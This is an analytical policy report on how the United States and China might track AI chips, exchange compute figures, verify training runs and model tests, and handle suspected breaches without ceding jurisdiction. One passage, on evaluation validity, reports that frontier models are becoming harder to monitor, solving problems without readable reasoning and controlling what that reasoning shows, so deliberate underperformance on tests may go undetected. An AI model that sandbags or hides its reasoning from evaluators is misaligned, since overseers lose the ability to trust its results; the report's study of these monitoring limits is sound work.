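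China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Operators could face conflicting demands from the two governments. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, write that in 2025 China warned companies that carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. An operator that asked every customer about ownership because Malaysian law required it would find it easier to justify itself to Beijing than one that asked only Chinese customers because Washington required it.

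### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

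The American rule restricts remote use of American chips, while the Chinese draft does not restrict remote use of Chinese models. The draft also seems to place fewer demands on foreign companies, because it mainly concerns what leaves China. Both could still apply if the Chinese developer in Malaysia ran a restricted model on its 800 rented H100s. The developer might need China's permission for the model, and the operator would need American permission for the chips.

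The draft could also complicate compute reporting. Reporting the number of chips should cause no difficulty, but describing in detail how a cluster's chips are connected might count as exporting controlled technology. Negotiators could ask Beijing to exempt the reports, or limit the reports to numbers.

### Four routes for the same figure

Suppose the United States and China agree to exchange figures on computing power rented abroad, and Malaysia is willing to help. A Malaysian operator would report that it rents 800 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. The route this report takes to the two governments mostly determines what sending it concedes about jurisdiction.

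The operator could send its computing power figure directly to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US government would get the figure quickly and could question the person who wrote it. This route concedes the most to US jurisdiction, especially if the figure is part of a licence application. BIS already asks for something similar inside China. Under a January 2026 policy described in its *News and Updates* (2026), BIS considers applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip there only if the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. The buyer can call this a condition of sale, like a warranty term. That argument is reasonable at the time of purchase but gets weaker if the duty continues for years.

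If the operator instead reported to a Malaysian ministry under Malaysian law, the ministry could pass the figure on to Washington, and Malaysia would concede only that Washington has an interest in it. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so the ministry may soon have much of this information. Singapore has gone further, since Wong says his government knows exactly how operators there deploy their chips.

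This route is weak because the receiving government has to trust the sending one, or visit. In June 2025 American officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, on site with Singapore's cooperation. Yet Okun and Viterale write that American authorities still suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China. A visit can confirm which chips are in a building that day, but the owner may have others elsewhere. The home government also needs the power to collect the figures, which the American government may lack for many American companies.

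A neutral technical body could receive the figures from both sides. It could match the serial numbers of chips sold against those of chips installed and tell each government only about the mismatches, so that neither saw the other's customer list. However, the body would hold a list of potential targets. If it also asked about mismatches, it might begin to look like an inspectorate, which the US government has said it will not accept. The terms could let it report that two records differ without letting it demand an explanation.

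The last route is a simultaneous exchange of sealed declarations. On March 1 each government writes its declaration, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that produces a short code. The random string makes it infeasible to work out the file from its code. Without it, the other side could identify a declaration that said only "800" by trying every number. The governments swap codes that day and swap the files on March 10. Each then recalculates the other's code to confirm that the file hasn't changed since March 1, since changing even one digit would change the code.

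Governments concede the least by exchanging files, because each gives its file in return for the other's rather than in answer to a demand. But the code proves only that a declaration hasn't changed, not that it was true. One government could also read the other's file and then refuse to open its own. The governments could limit this risk by sealing each site's figures separately and opening a few at a time.

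For the United States and China, the most promising combination is probably for each government to collect figures at home and exchange them under seal. Neither would have to apply the other's law or accept a new institution. Malaysia would still have to agree to supply figures on the chips it hosts, and would probably want something in return.

### How well can anyone track the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track every new AI chip from the foundry to the data centre. Few companies make the essential parts. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, three companies make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They argue that if tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Their engineering case is convincing, but they assume that somebody has the authority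 to order the halt.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large facilities. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. By the same ratio, a site at the American threshold of 757 H100s would need only about three-quarters of a megawatt, which is much too small to find this way.

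Small errors in a registry would also matter. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough, if all were H100s, to fill more than 260 sites just under the threshold. Customer checks could catch some of these sites, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can divide its work among several providers. The American rule counts "linked data centers" together, which should catch a single training run across several sites, but a company could still run separate experiments at unconnected sites.

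Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors, and legal and commercial obstacles. Chipmaking is now concentrated in a few companies, mostly in Taiwan, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last long.

### Taiwan's place in a chip registry

A registry that left out Taiwan would have no independent total to check other figures against. Suppose TSMC and the companies that package its chips finish a million AI chips in a year, and governments declare 940,000 new ones in their data centres. Some of the other 60,000 might be faulty or in warehouses, but 60,000 chips would be enough for 79 sites just under the American threshold. Nobody would know to look for them unless the registry included the production figure.

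Other companies could supply some of the missing figures. Nvidia knows how many chips it has received from TSMC, but not how many TSMC made for other designers. The memory makers, which are South Korean and American, know how much they sold. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so sales of five million stacks would suggest about a million H100s. This is only a rough check because other chips use different numbers of stacks.

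One way to include Taiwan is for TSMC to report as a company. Its contract with the technical body could require a yearly total for each type of chip, and the agreement between governments would not have to mention Taipei. Washington already deals with chipmakers directly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) increased the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Data centre operators in Taiwan could also report their installed chips as companies.

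American export rules also use a form of neutral naming. They often refer to a "destination" instead of a country, and they list Macau separately even though nobody disputes that it belongs to China, so a separate entry need not imply statehood. The November rule also names Taiwan separately from the country groups when it sets out which chip designers can qualify as authorised. A registry could avoid the question more completely by listing each factory under its company and a site number, such as "TSMC, site 14", with no column for a country.

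Beijing would probably find a company easier to accept than a government, but it might still insist on "Taiwan, China" in the address or ask to receive the figures first. It would also object if TSMC's reports named the designer of each chip, because they would help Washington find Chinese companies that had got round the new American rule. That rule stops Chinese chip designers from using foreign foundries such as TSMC, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Reporting only totals would meet this objection, though it would make missing chips harder to trace.

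Taipei would likely object for almost the opposite reason. If foreign governments arranged everything with TSMC, that would treat the elected government as irrelevant to Taiwan's most important industry, and Beijing could cite this later. Taipei may also regard production figures as security information, since China has not ruled out taking the island by force. It would have little reason to allow the reports if everyone except Taipei received the results.

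Taipei could address the first concern by authorising TSMC's reports under its own law and telling the technical body so in a letter, much as its nuclear regulator did with the IAEA. Taipei could say that TSMC reports with its permission, while Beijing could say that it has dealt only with a company. The body could publish the worldwide total so that Taipei could see it without a seat. If either side still refused, the registry could start with figures from Nvidia and the memory makers and mark TSMC's production as "not reported" to show that the count is incomplete.

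## What can be checked when the parties do not trust each other?

If the United States and China exchanged chip counts and test summaries for a year, each would soon want to check what the other had sent. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The two governments would mostly want to check three claims:

- The model that the institute tested is the one the company released.
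- A declared data centre carried out no large training run.
- Neither country has an undeclared data centre big enough to matter.

Checking the tested model involves one file and a few days of records. Checking for a training run is harder because the verifier must account for months of work by thousands of chips, but it knows where the chips are. An undeclared data centre could be almost anywhere in the country, and it has no known operator to question. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to notice, so a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part. Even perfect checks at declared sites would not reveal an undeclared one.

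### Why hidden sites are the hardest problem

Satellites become unreliable for detecting AI sites below about 10,000 H100s, mainly because smaller sites have less distinctive cooling equipment, which is the best outside clue that a building contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

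Electricity records have a similar limit. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and so do many ordinary businesses. The verifier would also need the local utility's cooperation. It could use satellites without anyone's permission, and Scher and Thiergart thought governments could have them ready for this work within a year, but doubted that the images could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

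All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Even 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the extreme case of a seabed site with the power of 100,000 H100s. It finds the idea technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Other governments would be most likely to notice the site during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. An underground site would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but might be easier to find once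 running.

Governments do better to track chips before anyone installs them, using a chip registry. A registry can catch only violations that need many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A limit on very large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on research.

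### Evidence from the chips themselves

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices attached to the machines, one to record network traffic and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each approach could in principle address all three claims on its own, so the verifier could still use the others if one failed.

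The chip approach starts with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign a certificate stating which model produced a given output. A second feature, confidential computing, lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data that even the machine's owner can't read. An institute could then test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

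Companies already sell chips with both features. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants inspected the code and then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that the technology needs more research before governments can depend on it.

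The security record explains this caution. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust that the American designer had not built in a secret way around the protections.

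### What a power meter can show

Attached devices avoid much of this problem because nobody has to trust the AI chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, which here meant answering users' requests and sitting idle. It caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among the permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

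The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 757 chips would produce about 86 false alarms an hour. The experiment used a small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector.

The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own machines. If they forget to include some permitted activity, the detector raises alarms almost constantly and they soon notice. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the detector by running known training, but this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

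A separate experiment asked how much hidden work a power meter could rule out. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple sum:

energy used = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. The energy for each operation depends on the type of arithmetic and the chip's settings, so many combinations of work and settings can produce the same reading. On Nvidia A100 chips, a verifier with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst-case figure fell to 0.059.

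For a cluster capable of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the period, this would reduce the possible hidden work from 1.16 × 10<sup>25</sup> to about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Power meters therefore seem useful alongside re-running, but weak without it. Both figures assume that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot confirm.

### What people can reveal

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, so governments could begin using them quickly. Nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team.

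Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that a country might oversee interviews with its own researchers to prevent misconduct. That would make interviews easier for a government to accept, but a Chinese engineer might say very little with a Chinese official in the room.

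People may also become less useful as witnesses. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and they are harder to detect than human researchers. National intelligence would still help. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 set a good precedent by letting each side monitor the other with its own technical means and forbidding interference with that monitoring.

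### Recording everything and checking a little

The most detailed plan for a declared data centre combines network recording with random checks. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A splitter on each cable between the AI machines and the outside world copies the traffic. The splitter is just fused strands of glass, so both sides can inspect it.
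2. A simple device runs each batch of traffic through a hash function, the same kind of calculation that could seal chip declarations. Only the resulting codes go to the verifier. The operator repeats the calculation to confirm that the device has sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and lists what each batch contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some batches at random.
5. The operator loads those batches into a sealed group of computers at the site. Computers trusted by different parties check the batches against the codes, re-run the work and test whether it followed the rules.
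6. If the computers agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, no result leaves and the parties investigate.

The codes commit the operator to a record before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If the operator can't produce a batch that matches the code, it fails the check.

This design calls for at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, so the two sides don't need to trust the same one. China, for example, would trust its own computer and would not have to rely on the output of an American one. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build a computer that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

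Re-running the work is hard because small differences in software or in how a chip groups its calculations can change the result. One critic of the draft argued that making results exactly repeatable would mean freezing or constantly rechecking all of a data centre's software. Cankaya replied that most software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this but said training is harder to repeat exactly because each step depends on the ones before it. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running randomly chosen segments of training and accepting approximate matches, though they say this needs further tests against faked results. It would be sensible to begin with sites that claim only to run finished models.

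The equipment is at an early stage. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that recording devices on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Devices on the much busier inside connections would need to be introduced gradually. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

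Two companies have gone beyond designs. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records traffic and re-runs work on a rack of H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Their request may bring more money and test sites.

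### What 300 random checks can find

Suppose 1% of an operator's committed records are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so 300 checks have about a 95.1% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). That chance is almost the same whether the operator has a million records or a billion, which makes random checking practical for very large data centres.

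| Random checks | Chance of finding a false record if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

Rare violations are much harder to find. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. This may not matter for a training run, which would leave many false records, but it matters a great deal if the violation is a single dangerous answer about a pathogen.

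The arithmetic also assumes that checks detect every false record they examine. If they detect only half, the 95.1% falls to about 78%. If one honest record in 1,000 fails a check because of a technical fault, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. An honest operator audited every month would then have false alarms in about three months a year, so one mismatch can't prove cheating.

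Above all, random checks cover only records that exist. If data leaves on a cable without a recording device, or the operator trains the model at another site, there is no code for that activity for the verifier to pick. All 300 checks would still pass, however large the hidden training run was.

### A jointly overseen data centre, or a mathematical proof

Cankaya proposes checking inside the operator's building so that secret data never leaves. Harack and colleagues prefer a separate data centre that both sides oversee. The operator's machines would commit to their records in much the same way. The operator would later bring the selected data to the joint centre, where computers would confirm that it matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

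A joint centre needs heavy protection in only one place, whereas Cankaya's plan needs a sealed room at every site. But the joint centre would hold both countries' secrets, and it must be on some country's territory. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. In April 2026 Harack still expected a full system to take a few years.

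A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for such a centre. It is a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, while keeping the model's weights secret. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the main advantage is that anyone can check a proof without trusting the hardware that made it, whereas protected chips require trust in the manufacturer, and re-running work with several providers requires at least one of them to be honest.

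The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. In one published test, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an A100. Random sampling makes this more manageable, since 300 such proofs would take one chip just under three days. On Cankaya's scaling assumption, a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as long. It is also difficult for proof systems to reproduce the rounding that AI chips do, and researchers haven't solved this for large models.

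The idea also has support in China. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) for tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. This is encouraging because a method supported only by American researchers would look like an American inspection in another form. Still, a proof about one answer or training run does not show that the developer did nothing else.

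### The right model and the right test

Verification has to establish that an evaluation is both authentic and valid. An evaluation is authentic if the institute gave the right test to the right model and nobody altered the result, and valid if the test reveals what the governments want to know. Most of the technology described above helps only with authenticity.

Suppose CAISI tests an American model with 100 questions about pathogens, half of them from a Chinese institute. Before the test, the developer sends Beijing a hash of the model's weights, and the two institutes exchange hashes of their questions. A protected chip confirms that the weights and questions match the hashes, runs the test and signs the score. After the release, re-running a random sample of the public product's queries can show whether it uses the same weights.

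These steps would catch a developer that submitted a weaker model for testing. They would also flag innocent updates to the weights, so the agreement would need to specify how much retraining requires a new test. It would also have to cover the instructions and tools that a company adds around a model, since these can change what the model does without changing the weights.

An authentic score can still understate what a model can do. If the model answers only 30 questions, the signature proves that it answered 30, but it may be able to answer more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt advanced AI development, says in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, even if the verifier has correctly identified the model.

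Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the better ways to notice that it is deliberately underperforming, but it is becoming less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without reasoning that an observer can read. They have also become better at following instructions to control what their written reasoning shows. In the three-stage schedule for access to a model, specialists read its reasoning after a suspicious drop in its score. They might now find no evidence of deliberate underperformance and still be unable to rule it out.

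Harack gives two reasons to hide test questions from the developer. A good question about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. But Dong wants tests that others can repeat, and a developer can hardly challenge a bad question it has never seen. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and some retired questions while keeping the current ones secret.

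An agreement on model tests should therefore require separate reports on authenticity and validity. Both governments might accept the finding that "this model answered 30 of these 100 questions" while their specialists still disagreed about whether the model was safe.

### Whose authority each method implies

A technical method can look neutral and still give one party power over another.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Authority that accepting it implies |
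|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The designer, the factory and whoever approves the chip's software | Whoever approves the software may influence what the owner can run |
| Network recording and random checks | Each side's own computer; both sides inspect the splitters and guard the site | The verifier may place equipment at the site and choose which records to check |
| Power sensors | The sensor and the people who record permitted work | Inspectors may enter and supervise that recording |
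| Whistleblowers and interviews | The witnesses and whoever protects them | An outside body may question staff, unless their own government does so |
| Satellites and intelligence | The observing state's own agencies | None, because the observed state gives no permission |
| Joint data centre | Both sides' guards and equipment, and the host state | The host state has power over the site unless it grants an exemption |
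| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Very little, beyond agreement on what to prove |

A zero-knowledge proof might allow China to check an American training claim without sending anyone to the United States. The agreement would still have to define a "large" training run, and it should set its own threshold, because one borrowed from the EU AI Act would tie both countries to a law that the EU could amend.

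Someone also has to certify the equipment. The United States would not want a Chinese laboratory to decide which devices belong in American data centres, and China would object to the reverse. Each government's own laboratory could examine the same design, and the operator could install a device only after both laboratories had approved it. Neither laboratory would need to recognise the other's certificate. Shih and colleagues discuss research and development that both countries could trust, and a jointly developed design would probably make double approval easier.

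Someone has to authorise bringing the verification equipment into the building. The operator's own government could do so under domestic law, and a savings clause could state that the equipment's presence is not evidence for or against a foreign right to inspect. The wording would also need to cover maintenance visits.

Cankaya's system would let a verifier examine old records with new programs, which is useful if someone discovers a new way to detect cheating. But the verifier could also use a new program to search three years of records for something the operator never agreed to disclose. The computers should therefore run a new program only if both sides have signed it. This gives the operator a veto over better tests, but without the veto the verifier could extend its authority by updating the software.

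A party that accepted chips that stop working without regular approval would concede even more, because such chips can be used to punish as well as to check. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the verifier see each approval without being able to block it. The second option is much better for an agreement that leaves authority undecided.

None of these arrangements gets an inspector into an undeclared site, because the site's owner will not invite one. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has agreed to appoint. The host would keep some control over who decides, but it would still accept in advance that an international judge could order a search on its territory.

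## How would a full agreement handle a suspected breach?

A judge who could order searches in other countries would be useful only if states had agreed to obey the orders. Three published designs for AI agreements give comparable power to an American-Chinese council, national testing institutes and an international agency.

### Who would judge compliance in the published designs?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the fullest draft agreement, with 15 articles. Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a level that DeepSeek-V3 passed in 2024. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which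 together would have cost over $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility.

A technical body would coordinate the monitoring under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could order an inspection of a suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours, and could find that a party had broken the agreement. It would act by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection or a finding against itself. Other parties would have no such veto, and the two countries could also amend the agreement without them.

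Even in this design, the most centralised of the three, a party could still act alone if the Council deadlocked. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking and military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues intend these as a last resort and would have the Council review each one, but the party would not need its permission first.

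A government that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other parties could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in past treaties.

They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. On the path they sketch, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. In the second stage, the two countries would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage, and the full agreement would start in the fourth. The incident channel that the two governments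 announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, and governments could go that far without accepting the Council.

The draft has no savings clause, so a government that joined would concede that outsiders may approve and inspect AI work on its territory. The omission is especially awkward for Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, much as it does in nuclear matters. But the draft also has a presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to "entities outside a Party State", so whether TSMC could easily buy a new machine might depend on whether Taiwan was part of China.

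*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists provisions for a treaty that makes a pause conditional on evidence of danger, but it includes no procedure for a suspected breach and no savings clause. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and examine models above it. If they judged a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that the developer paused. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would probably have to accept each other's results. The United States and China would then each rely on the other country's institute to judge that country's models.

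In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building an international agency in five phases. National institutes would test models and share their methods, and governments would agree on standards at AI summits. The agency would then monitor compliance, starting with mild steps such as comparing a company's published safety policy with independent findings. Data centre inspections would come last.

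Parties would therefore concede authority gradually. But Belfield also proposes a companion agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. A country could then lose its chip supply over an adverse report, so the report would in effect be a ruling. Belfield describes institutions and the steps towards them but does not draft treaty wording, so later negotiators would have to write any savings clause.

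### An illustrative agreement in six parts

The agreement below illustrates how the United States and China might handle a suspected breach without a judge. It is non-binding, no government has proposed it, and its numbers are assumptions.

1. Neutral party names. The governments are "participants", and the reports list sites by company and number, as in the chip registry described earlier.
2. Savings clause. The sample clause given earlier covers every report, reply, visit and refusal.
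3. Reporting annex. Fifteen days after each quarter ends, the participants exchange sealed reports on every site with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Each report divides the site's possible chip-hours into time used, time idle and time under repair, and the total must be right to within 2%. Participants also list every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
4. Access stages. Each country's own institute tests its models under the three-stage schedule. For sites, access starts with documents and widens to a managed visit if the documents leave a question open.
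5. Fact-finding procedure. Each participant names two specialists to a team, and both accept a chair from a third country. The team reports facts and may not say whether anyone broke the agreement. Members who disagree write their own paragraphs. Each participant then decides its own response and states what would end it.
6. Expiry and review. The agreement lasts one year. Before renewing it, the participants review the thresholds and deadlines.

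At a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, an operator could hide about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a quarter within the 2% allowance. That is below the reporting level for training runs, but a run spread over two quarters could exceed it. The participants should also add up each site's small gaps over the year.

### An unexplained gap

Suppose an American site has 100,000 H100s and has declared no training run. In a 90-day quarter, its chips could run for 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 90), but the site's report accounts for only 176 million. At 40% utilisation, the missing 40 million chip-hours would amount to about 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than five times the reporting level.

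Beijing asks for clarification. Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, the same deadlines as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Meanwhile, the operator keeps all its records for the quarter. Washington may have no power to make the operator explain, but the operator shares its bills voluntarily. One customer had moved to a new billing system, and the report had left out 27 million of that customer's chip-hours.

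That leaves 13 million chip-hours, or about 6,000 chips running all quarter. Washington says these chips did classified work and declines to describe it. They could have performed about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, still enough for an undeclared training run, so Beijing asks for a managed visit.

Washington invites the team under American law, and the visit begins on day 15. The host covers the labels on the machines and refuses to hand over their activity logs. Instead, it shows the team that the 6,000 chips are in six groups of 1,000, with no fast connection between the groups. One group running all quarter could carry out only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of the reporting level. The team traces the cables and reads the maintenance records. On day 27 it sends both governments this finding:

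> Bills account for 27 million of the 40 million missing chip-hours. The host refused to provide logs for the other 13 million, citing national security. On the day of the visit, the chips concerned were in six groups of 1,000, with no fast connection between the groups. The operator's maintenance records list no rewiring during the quarter, but the team could not check those records against another source.

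The two Chinese specialists add that the operator could have rewired the chips before the visit and left the change out of its records. They also point out that developers can sometimes train one model across groups of chips with slow connections between them. The two American specialists reply that the team found no sign of either.

Washington considers the matter closed. On day 30 Beijing announces that it will withhold its next report on one site of similar size until the operator installs devices that record traffic between the six groups. Washington might well agree, because the devices would let it answer the same question next time without revealing the classified work. If Washington refuses, it loses the figures for one site but still receives the rest.

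### Why the team makes no ruling

Both governments could accept the whole finding because no part of it depends on who had the right to ask. A ruling, by contrast, would require the team to decide whether the annex covers classified work, how much evidence is enough, and whether Washington's security concern was genuine. The team would need authority to decide those questions, and the participants have left that authority undecided.

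Beijing doesn't need a ruling to respond, because it is withholding its own report, which it never had a legal duty to send. Lawyers call this retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. Under a binding treaty, Beijing would have a duty to report and would need a legal reason to stop. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one party to suspend a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other, but Beijing would risk a court later deciding that there had been no such breach.

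Some findings, however, depend on interpretation. Suppose the 6,000 chips had been improving an existing model. Scher and colleagues count that as a training run, but another reader might reserve the term for building a new model. If the annex did not define the term, the team could give the figures under both readings and leave the governments to disagree. The phrase "could not check" may also sound like an accusation in a newspaper, so the team should say whether the host withheld the evidence or the evidence never existed.

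### Why one alert should not suspend the agreement

Most alerts would probably be false, even with a fairly good check. Suppose that one report in 1,000 hides a violation, that the check on chip-hours flags 90% of those, and that billing errors and broken meters cause an unexplained gap in 1% of honest reports. Among 1,000 reports, the check would produce about 0.9 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about one alert in 12 would be real.

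If the two countries exchanged 200 site reports each quarter and every alert suspended the agreement, a false alarm would probably suspend it in the first quarter even if nobody cheated. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per report, the chance of at least one that quarter would be about 87% (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>).

Clarification and a visit considerably raise the odds that a gap still open afterwards is a real violation. Under the table's assumptions, each step clears 90% of the honest gaps still open, but clarification also wrongly clears 20% of the real violations, and the visit wrongly clears 30% of those that remain.

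| Alerts still open, per 1,000 reports | False | Real | Chance that an open alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the check on chip-hours | 10.0 | 0.90 | 8% |
| After clarification | 1.0 | 0.72 | 42% |
| After a managed visit | 0.1 | 0.50 | 83% |

The extra steps also clear some cheats, and the full procedure misses half of all real violations. The 83% is probably too high for the American site, because classified work there can leave a false alert unresolved after both steps. That figure also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. If one report in 100 hid a violation, about 48% of first alerts would be real. It therefore makes sense for an alert to trigger a question, and for an unresolved finding to trigger a limited response.

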